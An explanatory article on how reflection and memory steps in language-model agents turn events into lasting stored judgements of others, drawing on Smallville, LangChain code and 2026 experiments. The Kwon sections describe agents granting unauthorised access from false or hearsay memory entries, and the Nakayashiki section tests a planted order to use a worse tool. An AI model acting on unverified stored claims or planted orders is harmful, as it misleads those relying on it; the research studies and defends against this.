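# How reflection steps in AI agents turn events into lasting judgements of other agents

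## What is a reflection step, and what does it write about other agents?

A reflection step is a routine in some AI agents in which a language model reads part of the agent's written memory, draws general conclusions from it and stores them as further memory. An agent here is a program that lets a language model choose its actions and inserts text from memory into the model's prompt. The conclusions may be about the agent itself, its work or the others it deals with. For example, an agent with the memory "Bob kept the shared money on Tuesday" may conclude that "Bob is untrustworthy", which is a judgement of his character. Once stored, that judgement may still appear in the agent's prompts long after the event.

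### An agent's past is text

A language model ordinarily keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface to its Claude models as "stateless" by default, so the programmer resends the whole conversation with every request. An optional beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. According to the guide, programmers can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves. The model has no memory of earlier calls to check the text against, so it cannot use memory to tell whether a sentence about Bob is true.

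Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the arrangement into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the model π chooses an action *a* based on the present input *x*, what the reading function *R* retrieves from the memory *M*, and the current goals *g*. A writing function *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any reward *r*. *U* can append, summarise, merge and delete entries. Actions determine what enters the memory, and the memory shapes later actions. For instance, an agent that refuses to deal with Bob will record little about how Bob behaves.

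Suppose that an agent and Bob divide a sum of money once a day for five days, and that Bob shares it every day except the third. Each event gives the agent an observation, a memory record of that one event. The memory stream is the dated list of all the agent's observations, together with its plans and its reflections. The stream soon grows too long to be useful in a prompt, so the program selects a few records for the decision at hand, which is retrieval. A reflection is a general conclusion that the model writes from several records and stores for later use. Some agents have no stream and keep a running summary, a single text about the past that the model rewrites after each episode. The simplest design shows the model the raw history, the unsummarised record of past moves. The same five days could then reach the model in quite different words:

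| Form of memory | What the model might read about Bob |
|---|---|
| Raw history | Shared, shared, kept the money, shared, shared |
| Retrieved observations | "Day 3: Bob kept the shared money." "Day 5: Bob shared the money." |
| Reflection | "Bob is unreliable where money is at stake." |
| Running summary | "Bob and I have divided money five times. Bob usually shares but has let me down, so I should be careful." |

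A reader can count four good days out of five only from the raw history. A reflection, summary or note that attributes a lasting quality to another agent or group, as in the last two rows, can be called a stored judgement. In Du's more innocent example of the step from events to conclusions, a user corrects a date format three times and the agent records the general fact that the user prefers day before month. The three corrections agree, so the conclusion is fairly safe. Bob's five days were mixed, so the model has to weigh them when it picks an adjective.

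### Two senses of "reflection"

In AI, "reflection" can also mean reconsidering an answer before giving it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a product for each meaning. With "outcomes", a separate grader compares a piece of work with a written standard and sends it back for revision if it falls short. With "dreaming", a scheduled process reviews past sessions and revises the agent's memory. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each job reads an existing memory store and between one and 100 transcripts, then writes a new store. The job merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. It leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

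Dreaming is the kind of reflection step that can shape later judgements of Bob, although Anthropic's own examples concern coding preferences and workarounds for awkward file types, not anybody's character. Reflexion, a 2023 system that Du also covers, is a borderline case. After a task, the model writes a critique of its own attempt and keeps it for the next one, so it writes to memory but judges itself rather than another agent. The practical test is whether any text survives into a later call, because an agent that reconsiders an answer without saving anything has nothing from that step to use when it next meets Bob.

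### The game behind many of the experiments

To find out whether a stored judgement changes conduct, researchers need a situation in which trust has a price. The usual choice is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma: each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in succession. Each player either cooperates or defects, defection being the uncooperative move. With commonly used numbers the payoffs are as follows, the agent's first and Bob's second:

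| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other numbers also work, as long as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). If Bob cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher in both cases, and the same is true for Bob, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Many experimenters also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The numbers here meet that condition, since R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

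In a single round, a self-interested player does not need to judge Bob, because defecting is the better move whatever Bob does. Over repeated rounds, players can reward or punish earlier moves, so it helps to know how Bob will respond. Suppose Bob defects by mistake in the first of ten rounds while the agent cooperates. If both cooperate from then on, the agent finishes with 27 points and Bob with 32. If the agent concludes that Bob is untrustworthy and both defect for the remaining nine rounds, the agent finishes with 9 and Bob with 14.

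Unforgiving play is not always a mistake. In comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, the mathematician John Nash described a strategy now called GRIM, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash observed that GRIM is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, because if both players use it, neither gains by switching. The threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation. Distrust after a defection becomes a grudge only when it lasts longer than the partner's whole record justifies.

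### Smallville

The reflection step comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which did not set out to study defection. Park, Morris and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town similar to the computer game The Sims, and had a version of ChatGPT run each of its 25 inhabitants for two days of game time. They wanted characters who were believable in the way that animated film characters are, for use in games, rehearsing difficult conversations and testing designs for social platforms. *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes Park's hope that such agents would help social scientists simulate how large groups behave.

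Agents working only from raw observations made disappointing characters. The researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a student absorbed in a research paper, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflections, the agent named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour, because Wolfgang appeared most often in its records, although the two only ever passed each other in the building. With reflections, including one about Klaus's passion for research and one about an interest he shared with Maria Lopez, who was also doing research, it named Maria. Maria's agent was asked what to give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, it answered that it did not know what he liked, despite having many encounters with him on record. With them, it suggested books or software for composing music, because Wolfgang was interested in mathematical music composition.

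In both cases, memory contained the evidence but not the generalisation, and a plain summary didn't supply it. When Park and colleagues condensed all the experiences of Isabella, who runs the café, and asked what she was passionate about, the answer was vague and mentioned collaborations and cleanliness. They solved this by having the model write insights from selected records a few times a day and store them with the observations so that they could be retrieved too.

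The inferences in these examples are harmless and concern what people enjoy. But agents in the town also judged each other's character, and not all of these judgements came from experience. The designers wrote a paragraph of biography for each agent and split it into initial memories, so John Lin, the pharmacist, started out believing that his neighbour Sam Moore was "a kind and nice man". In a sample conversation, another agent, Tom, told Isabella that he disliked Sam and found him out of touch with the community. Abigail, an animator, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv when she had no access to her observations, but called him "an incredible person" once her memory was restored.

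### What the believability test measured

Smallville was also the setting for one of the few experiments that remove reflection but keep the observations. Removing one component to see what changes is called an ablation. At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues asked the agents 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Four versions of each agent answered, as did a human crowdworker who had watched a replay of that agent's life and responded in character. One hundred raters then ranked the five answers to each question from most to least believable.

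The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a relative of the Elo system for rating chess players. The full version scored 29.89. Without reflections the score fell to 26.88, and without reflections or plans it fell to 25.64. Human role-players scored 22.95, and agents with no memory scored 21.21. If the researchers kept TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the first two versions means that the full one would win a direct comparison a little over two times in three. This advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but much smaller than the effect of "eight standard deviations" reported in the paper. That figure compares the full version with the agents that had no memory, and it is measured in units of the uncertainty of a rating rather than the spread of opinion among raters.

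All four versions drew on the same two simulated days, during which the agents had reflection switched on. Separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, so the researchers withheld the reflections only at the interview. They considered their figures conservative for that reason. The study therefore doesn't show how a town without reflection would have behaved. Du nonetheless reports that removing reflection made the agents degenerate into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues neither tested for this nor found it.

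More importantly, the raters were judging how lifelike the answers were, and a confident answer about Wolfgang's taste in music is more lifelike than "I don't know", whether or not it is right. The raters could also read the agent's entire memory stream, including its reflections, so an answer that repeated a reflection may have seemed well founded simply because it matched what they had read. Elsewhere in the study, Park and colleagues checked 453 answers about whether one agent knew of another and found six hallucinations, but knowing that someone exists is much easier than judging them fairly.

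The test also didn't cover cooperation. If anything, the agents were too agreeable, probably because developers train chat models to be polite, so they had few reasons to distrust each other. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her Valentine's party, even when it didn't suit her, and over time she adopted other people's interests as her own.

Later work has often gone no further than the same measure. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews 35 simulation studies and counts 22 whose only primary form of validation was subjective, and 15 that had no other kind. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) objects that researchers then use believable agents to justify exploring unfamiliar scenarios, where the plausibility of the simulation's mechanism is what matters. The objection applies to judgements of others, because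 an agent could hold a grudge for reasons unlike any human's and still give a convincing interview about it.

### The forms that judgements take in later systems

Designers who came after Smallville kept the idea of written conclusions but stored them in different ways. Some keep free-standing insights, as Park and colleagues did. The prompt has room for only some of the stored records, so the model will sometimes decide without an insight about Bob. Others keep a file on each partner, so that the notes on a partner are in the prompt whenever that partner is present. In Ellawela's *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), for example, agents that play a hidden-role game write a note on every other player at the end of each game and receive the accumulated notes at the start of the next. Ellawela calls these notes "observations", though many of them are stored judgements, such as that a player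 is "subtle".

A running summary is always in the prompt too, but each new version replaces the one before. Du warns of "summarization drift", in which each round of compression silently drops rare details until only a generic account remains. In Bob's case, the first detail lost might be the reason for keeping the money on day three, or the fact that it happened only once. The agent cannot recover such details unless the program has kept the observations somewhere else.

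## How do a few events become a lasting judgement of a partner?

Park and colleagues kept the observations. A Smallville agent that had concluded "Bob is untrustworthy" would still have had a separate record of each of the five days. Each record contained a sentence, the time the agent stored it and the time the agent last retrieved it. Two routines, one for writing reflections and one for choosing what went into the prompt, determined whether the judgement or the records behind it affected a later decision.

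### Writing the reflection

When an agent stores an event, the program has the model rate the event's "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10. The instructions give brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The program does not re-rate events later. If the agent learns on day four that Bob needed the money for a neighbour's medicine, the record of day three keeps its original rating.

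The program adds up the ratings of the latest events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. If the model rates Bob's defection at 8, that event supplies about a twentieth of the total, and the rest comes from other events the agent has seen. At an average rating of 2, the agent needs 76 events to pass the threshold. The timing of a judgement about Bob therefore depends mostly on events unrelated to him.

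Next, the model reads the 100 latest records and names the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them. For Klaus, the student, these included what topic he was passionate about and what his relationship with Maria was. The agent reflects on Bob only if one of the three questions is about him. A day when Bob keeps the money probably stands out more among 100 records than a day when he shares it as usual, so the agent may be more likely to ask about him after he keeps it. Park and colleagues did not measure this.

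The program uses each question as a search query over the whole memory stream, so it can retrieve records much older than the latest 100. It numbers the results and asks the model for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it. For example, the model concluded from statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores every insight as a new record, with pointers to the records the model cited. If the model writes five insights for each of three questions, one reflection adds 15 general statements to memory.

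In response to this request, the model can reduce four fair days and one unfair day to a single adjective describing the partner. It has to produce five insights however thin the evidence is, and the instructions don't require it to give counts, state its confidence or mention contrary cases. It could still write "Bob has shared the money four times out of five", but that is a tally, and the request is for "high-level" insights.

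Reflections can also build on earlier reflections. In the sample list about Klaus, the statement that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification was an earlier reflection, listed among the observations without a label. Park's Stanford lecture *Architecting Generative Agents* (2024) draws the result as a tree, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract thoughts above them. "Bob kept the shared money" could support "Bob is untrustworthy", which could support "I am too generous with my neighbours". If the model then reads the event and the judgement side by side, it may count the same evidence twice.

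### Choosing what the agent reads

A stored reflection has no effect until the program retrieves it. Smallville's program gives every record a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{2} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{3} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. Importance is the rating from 1 to 10. For relevance, the program converts the record and the current query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the record. The program then rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

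$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The highest-scoring records go into the prompt until there is no more room. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on evaluating memory systems, reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

Suppose it is the sixth day and the agent is about to meet Bob again. It wrote "Bob is untrustworthy" soon after the defection on day three and last read that sentence two hours ago, when it passed Bob in the street. It last read the record of the defection 72 hours ago. All the numbers below are invented except the decay rate. In this example, the agent's least recently read record was last read 120 hours ago, its most recently read one was read just now, and importance ratings in the stream run from 1 to 9. The records about keeping the money and being untrustworthy are each rated 7, and the record of sharing is rated 3.

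| Record | Hours since last read | Recency before rescaling | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob is untrustworthy." | 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.53 |
| "Day 3: Bob kept the shared money." | 72 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| "Day 5: Bob shared the money." | 24 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

The judgement ranks first by a wide margin, partly because rescaling widens the gap in recency between it and the defection from 0.29 to 0.65. Bob's good behaviour on day five ranks last, even though it is two days more recent than the defection, because the model rated it less poignant. This order hardly matters if the prompt has room for all three records, but if there is room for only one, the agent reads just the judgement.

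The table gives the judgement a higher relevance because of how the program searches memory. When one Smallville agent noticed another, the program searched the observer's memory with two queries, one about the agents' relationship and one about what the other agent was doing. "Bob is untrustworthy" directly answers the relationship query, while "Day 3: Bob kept the shared money" is partly about money and a particular day. The general sentence should therefore be closer to the query, but how much closer depends on the embedding model, and Park and colleagues don't report any measurements. The judgement doesn't need this advantage in the example, since it would still score 2.33 with the same relevance as the other two records.

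The program has the model summarise what the two queries returned, and the agent decides how to react based on that summary, so even a retrieved record may not reach the agent in its original words. When John Lin spoke to his son Eddy in the garden, the summary in Eddy's prompt described John as caring and interested in Eddy's schoolwork but did not mention any time he had shown this. An agent about to meet Bob could likewise read that Bob is untrustworthy but nothing about the money, even though both records are in its memory.

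### How recall keeps a judgement fresh

Smallville measures a record's recency from its last retrieval, not from the event. Each time the agent retrieves "Bob is untrustworthy", that sentence's recency returns to its maximum, which makes the program more likely to retrieve it again. If the agent sees Bob every day and recalls the sentence each time, the sentence's recency never falls below 0.89. The record of the defection itself is almost the same age, but after 30 days without a retrieval its recency would be 0.03.

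If the clock started when the agent wrote the record, the judgement in the table would score about 1.89 instead of 2.53. Its lead over the defection would shrink from 0.85 to about 0.2, and nearly all of the remaining lead would come from the assumption about relevance.

Some later designs deliberately favour memories that have been retrieved recently. Stanford's *CS 222*, the course for which Park gave the lecture, has students calculate recency from the last access time. Mem0's *Memory decay for long running agents* describes an optional setting that reinforces memories when an agent retrieves them, so that current projects outrank idle ones. This makes sense for projects, because frequent use is a fair sign that the information is still needed. But an agent can recall a judgement of Bob often just because it often meets Bob, which is no evidence that the judgement is true.

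*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of working memory in coding agents, found a more extreme case in its own software. The program reset a record's clock whenever it placed the record in the prompt, even if the agent had not asked for it. The times therefore showed what the program had recently displayed and were a poor guide to what the agent had needed.

Other programmers have weakened or removed the effect. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), a proposal for personalised conversational agents, combines the time since a memory's creation with the time since its last recall, so an old memory keeps losing some of its score however often the agent recalls it. Mesa-LLM, a simulation library, counts only from creation and by default keeps the latest 200 entries (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). After 200 newer entries, the agent has lost everything it had recorded about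 Bob, favourable or not.

The weights also affect which memories rank highest. For its coding agents, *Measure Before You Manage* adapted the Smallville formula with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. Recalling a judgement would then do less to keep it at the top. However, the defection on day three would outscore the good behaviour on day five by about 0.8 points instead of 0.08, because importance would count four times as much as recency. An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fourth term for emotional valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a memory is. An unpleasant memory gets 1.5 times the valence score of an equally strong pleasant one. Smallville's formula has no such term, so any preference for bad news must come from the importance ratings or the wording of the reflections.

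### What the sentence leaves out

"Bob is untrustworthy" leaves out how often Bob kept the money and why, details that a running summary can also lose. It also leaves out when he defected. The program records when the agent wrote the sentence, but a judgement written this morning may be based on something that happened months ago. The sentence also expresses no doubt, even if the model could just as easily have produced a milder word.

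Smallville's pointers could recover most of this, since they link each reflection to the records that the model cited. But Park and colleagues don't describe any step in which an agent follows the pointers before it reacts or speaks. The pointers also leave out any evidence that the model didn't cite, so a reflection that cites only the defection has no link to the four days on which Bob shared.

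LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, published its own version of the procedure, which keeps no usable pointers from insights to the records behind them. The model reads the latest 50 records instead of 100 and again writes five insights for each question, with the numbers of the supporting statements. The code that should connect those numbers to records is still marked "TODO", so the program stores each line as the model wrote it. An agent may later read that Bob is untrustworthy "because of 1, 5, 3". This looks like a citation, but neither the agent nor the program can check it, because the numbers refer to positions in a list that no longer exists. The code also has no expiry rule, so the insight stays in memory until something else removes it.

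LangChain instructs the model to write "novel" insights and not to repeat earlier ones. This prevents duplicates, but it could also discourage the model from confirming that an old judgement still holds or from writing a more careful version of it.

### Hearsay that becomes fact

The Smallville study did not test whether reflections sounded more certain than the evidence behind them. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined a related process in Mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to extract and store short factual statements from conversations. The experiments concern remarks about an employee's access rights, not events that the agent witnessed or anybody's character. They are relevant to reflection because the model again replaces a longer text with a short statement, which a later call reads without the original.

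In the main experiment, a message mentioned in passing that an employee called Alice had become an administrator, although she had only the lowest clearance, "viewer". In a later session, an agent read the stored memory and handled requests on Alice's behalf. It could grant or deny each request, or escalate it if it could not reliably determine her clearance. Kwon repeated this with ten messages and five requests per message, using five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B).

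Mem0 recorded Alice's new role as a plain fact every time, and each model wrongly granted 72% of the requests. The figure is the same for every model because it depends on the mix of requests. When Kwon tested three of the models at every level of clearance, they treated the stored claim as if it were true, granting everything an administrator is entitled to and refusing only what required an "owner".

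It is not quite right to call the original messages hedged, as Kwon does. One of them mentioned, between remarks about a broken coffee machine, that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 turned this into "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". The new version is more formal and has a date, but the original expressed no doubt for Mem0 to remove. The same problem affects a further test, in which four extraction models stored at least four out of five such messages without a hedge.

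A smaller trial gives better evidence that rewriting can remove doubt. Kwon gave claims about 12 invented people to Zep, a memory service that organises facts as a network and updates them over time. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact in 11 cases and dropped the source of an attributed claim in all 12, but it never turned "probably" into a flat fact. So the loss of doubt depends on the software and on how the speaker expressed the doubt.

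### Agents respond to the wording

To find out what such a loss does to decisions, Kwon left out the memory software and put different versions of the false claim directly in the prompt. Each percentage below is the share of 72 decisions in which the agent granted access that Alice should not have had:

| Wording of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
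|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A false attribution to an official system made no difference, and naming an ordinary user as the source had a large effect only on Haiku. Expressions of doubt changed every model's decisions. Because the prompts differed only in their wording, these results are stronger evidence about the effect of a stored sentence than results from the experiments in which the memory software also changed dates and sources.

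Some expressions of doubt worked badly. When the claim was that Alice was "reportedly" an admin, four of the five models granted access as often as they did for the flat statement, and Llama granted it 68% of the time. Kwon also searched three models' explanations of their decisions. In the grants examined, the explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never acknowledged the uncertainty, while Sonnet's did in 18 of 19. More capable models generally responded more to hedges, and the strongest, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted access in only 5% of decisions across three kinds of hearsay.

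The closest parallel to a judgement against Bob is a version in which Kwon reversed the error. Alice really was an administrator, but the memory listed her as only a viewer. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama all refused her legitimate requests. When the memory described her as "probably" only a viewer, Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests instead, but GPT-4o mini still refused. Somebody can therefore lose access they deserve because of a flat statement, as Bob could lose a partner because of "Bob is untrustworthy".

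Retrieval does not correct for this. Kwon measured how close different sentences were to "Alice's clearance is admin" in the embeddings that Mem0 used for the experiment. A confident paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.90, and a version with "probably" had 0.91. In a system like Smallville's, "Bob may be untrustworthy" would presumably be about as easy to retrieve as "Bob is untrustworthy".

### A true remark that goes out of date

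A memory of this kind can cause harm even if no one lied. Kwon also wrote conversations in which Alice really was promoted but later went back to viewer clearance. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their memory, and Sonnet granted none of the 16 unauthorised or doubtful requests with either product. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the old role, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These percentages come from only four constructed conversations per condition, with four requests each, so they don't indicate how often this happens in practice.

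### Keeping the doubt in the record

Kwon's proposed fix is to instruct the model that writes the memory to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of age, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". On hearsay, this reduced wrongful grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. The model still recorded the claim in all five cases. When the original statement was confident and authoritative, the memory kept the confident wording and the agent acted on it without escalating, so the new instructions did not make everything sound doubtful.

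Adding a warning afterwards was less effective. With an "unverified" label beside Mem0's flat statement, the five models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests. A stronger warning not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful grants, but agents then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. When the original message was kept word for word without a label, Sonnet escalated the requests, but the other four models granted 72% of them, just as they had with the rewritten version.

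The revised instructions also cannot help when the original claim is both confident and false. For that case, Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory and told them to check the memory against it. All three made the right decision every time. An agent judging Bob has the record of the five days instead of a directory, if the program puts that record in the prompt.

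## Do agents follow the written judgement more than the events behind it?

Suppose the program does put the record in the prompt, so the agent reads about all five days with Bob and also reads "Bob is untrustworthy". A cautious agent might refuse to deal with Bob even without the judgement, because the record shows that he kept the money once. To find out what the judgement adds, an experimenter has to keep the events the same, change only the written judgement and see whether the agent's choice changes.

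### The fixed-events test

Let *E* be the record of events, *J* a judgement that a model wrote from that record, and *J*₀ an unrelated sentence in the same format. The effect of the judgement is then

$$\Delta = P(\text{refuse} \mid E, J) - P(\text{refuse} \mid E, J_0)$$

Both agents read the same *E*, so *J* contains no new information about Bob. An agent that knew where *J* came from would have no reason to choose differently because of it, and Δ would be zero.

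A positive Δ shows that the judgement has some influence, but not that the agent follows it more than the events. If the judgement raises refusals from 5% to 15%, the agent still deals with Bob 85% of the time. The agent follows the judgement more than the events only if it usually acts on the judgement when the two conflict.

The experiments described so far don't meet this standard. The Smallville ablation scored interviews for believability and did not measure the agents' choices. Kwon varied only the wording of the claim about Alice, and the prompt contained no record of events that could have contradicted it.

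### A lesson from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran this kind of test on tools rather than partners. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two interchangeable tools that cost the same, and a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The gap was always too wide for one more success or failure to change which tool was better.

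Nakayashiki then scripted a previous run in which an agent used the better tool, and set its outcome to either a success or a temporary error. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system in which agents extract strategies from their successes and failures. Such a lesson closely resembles a reflection, although it comes from a single run.

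A fresh session of the same model, the "reader", then named the tool it would call first in the next run. Every reader had the complete log, which the prompt described as authoritative, and the result of the previous run. It also had one memory item: the lesson from that run, a lesson the model had written after the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers across all conditions.

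After a chance failure of the better tool, readers with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Readers with the irrelevant item did so in 0.4% of cases, as did readers with a lesson from a success. The main measure also subtracts any difference that the lesson made after a success, when there was no bad luck to pass on:

$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

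The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. Nakayashiki published the protocol and analysis code before collecting the data, so this comparison was chosen before the results were known.

Models varied widely around this average. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. Its last two columns cover rewritten instructions, described below.

| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant item | Lesson, with a note on judging decisions | Lesson, with one instruction for both outcomes |
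|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
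| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The lessons had an effect in these conditions, but no model followed them more often than it followed the log. Three models never chose the worse tool, and two others did so only occasionally. Qwen, the most affected, still followed the log in about six cases out of ten.

### Room for doubt

In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect of the lesson, measured as a difference like the 11.2 above, was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the rest. Without the statement, a reader might reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken, so switching was not clearly a mistake.

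But the readers with the irrelevant item also knew about the failure, and their switch rate was only 0.4% over all the tasks, so it must have been below 1% in each half. The lesson apparently led readers to act on a suspicion they would otherwise have dismissed. Where the log ruled out that suspicion, the remaining 4.2 points were errors.

Judging a partner is usually like doing the tasks without the statement. An agent can't tell from a log that Bob's lapses are independent events, and Bob may really have changed since last week. A judgement of Bob could therefore influence the agent more than a lesson about a tool would, but Nakayashiki's tasks can't show whether it does, because they involve nobody with motives.

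Good luck had almost no effect. When the previous run had succeeded by luck with the worse tool, readers chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant item. The main measure was 0.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Only DeepSeek showed a sign of an effect, choosing the worse tool in eight of 256 cases with the lesson and none without it. If the same were true of partners, one unlucky lapse would hurt a good partner more than one lucky success would help a bad one.

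ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that something was wrong with the run. After a lucky success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripts also differ, because the agent gives a reason only when it chooses the better tool. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

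### How the lessons misled readers

Some of the lessons were sensible, but readers misapplied them. In one backup task, Qwen wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one in the same run. This is reasonable advice during a failing run, but the agent that read it was about to start a new run. It called the worse tool first and cited the "stored guidance", although failures were independent according to the log.

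Grok argued more directly against the evidence in a lesson titled "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone", although those averages were the best evidence its reader had. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about a different task that "One failure is expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Nakayashiki chose these examples by fixed rules but did not count how often each type occurred.

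The experiment also included an order to use the worse tool on every run, with no reason given. Gemini obeyed it in 55% of cases. Kimi never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok obeyed it only four times, yet lessons from a chance failure changed both models' choices. A model that resists a planted order can therefore still act on a mistaken lesson it wrote itself. For example, an agent might ignore a planted order never to deal with Bob but still avoid him because of its own mistaken conclusion about him.

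The fixed-events test lacks a control in which readers see a plain restatement of the failure without advice. A lesson from a failure usually mentions the failure, so its readers read about it twice, and some of the 11.6% may come from that repetition. The lesson was not enough by itself to produce the effect, since readers who saw the same lesson after a reported success chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. Each model also read only its own lessons, so the three unaffected models may have written better lessons, read them more critically, or both.

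### Rewriting the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One was a three-sentence note with instructions to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was unsound. The note included a reminder that a single outcome does not settle whether a decision was sound. With this note, readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure in 7.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% without it.

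The other change replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single neutral one, and added "If nothing about how the task should be done needs to change, say so." This reduced the rate to 3.1%. Because it changed two things at once, the experiment can't show which helped. Smallville's prompt asks for five insights and doesn't include an option to say there are none.

Neither change worked for every model. Of the six most affected, the note clearly helped Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and the neutral instruction helped all but Mistral. The experiment also included only temporary errors, which readers could disregard without harm. If a tool had really broken, or Bob had really turned against the agent, a model with permission to change nothing might have missed it.

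### Do agents ignore their own conclusions?

Another study that included ReasoningBank seems to point the other way. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that learn from experience, using 13 models in nine environments. They damaged either the raw records of past attempts or the condensed lessons, for example by replacing them with material from unrelated tasks. Damaging the raw records lowered performance on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference.

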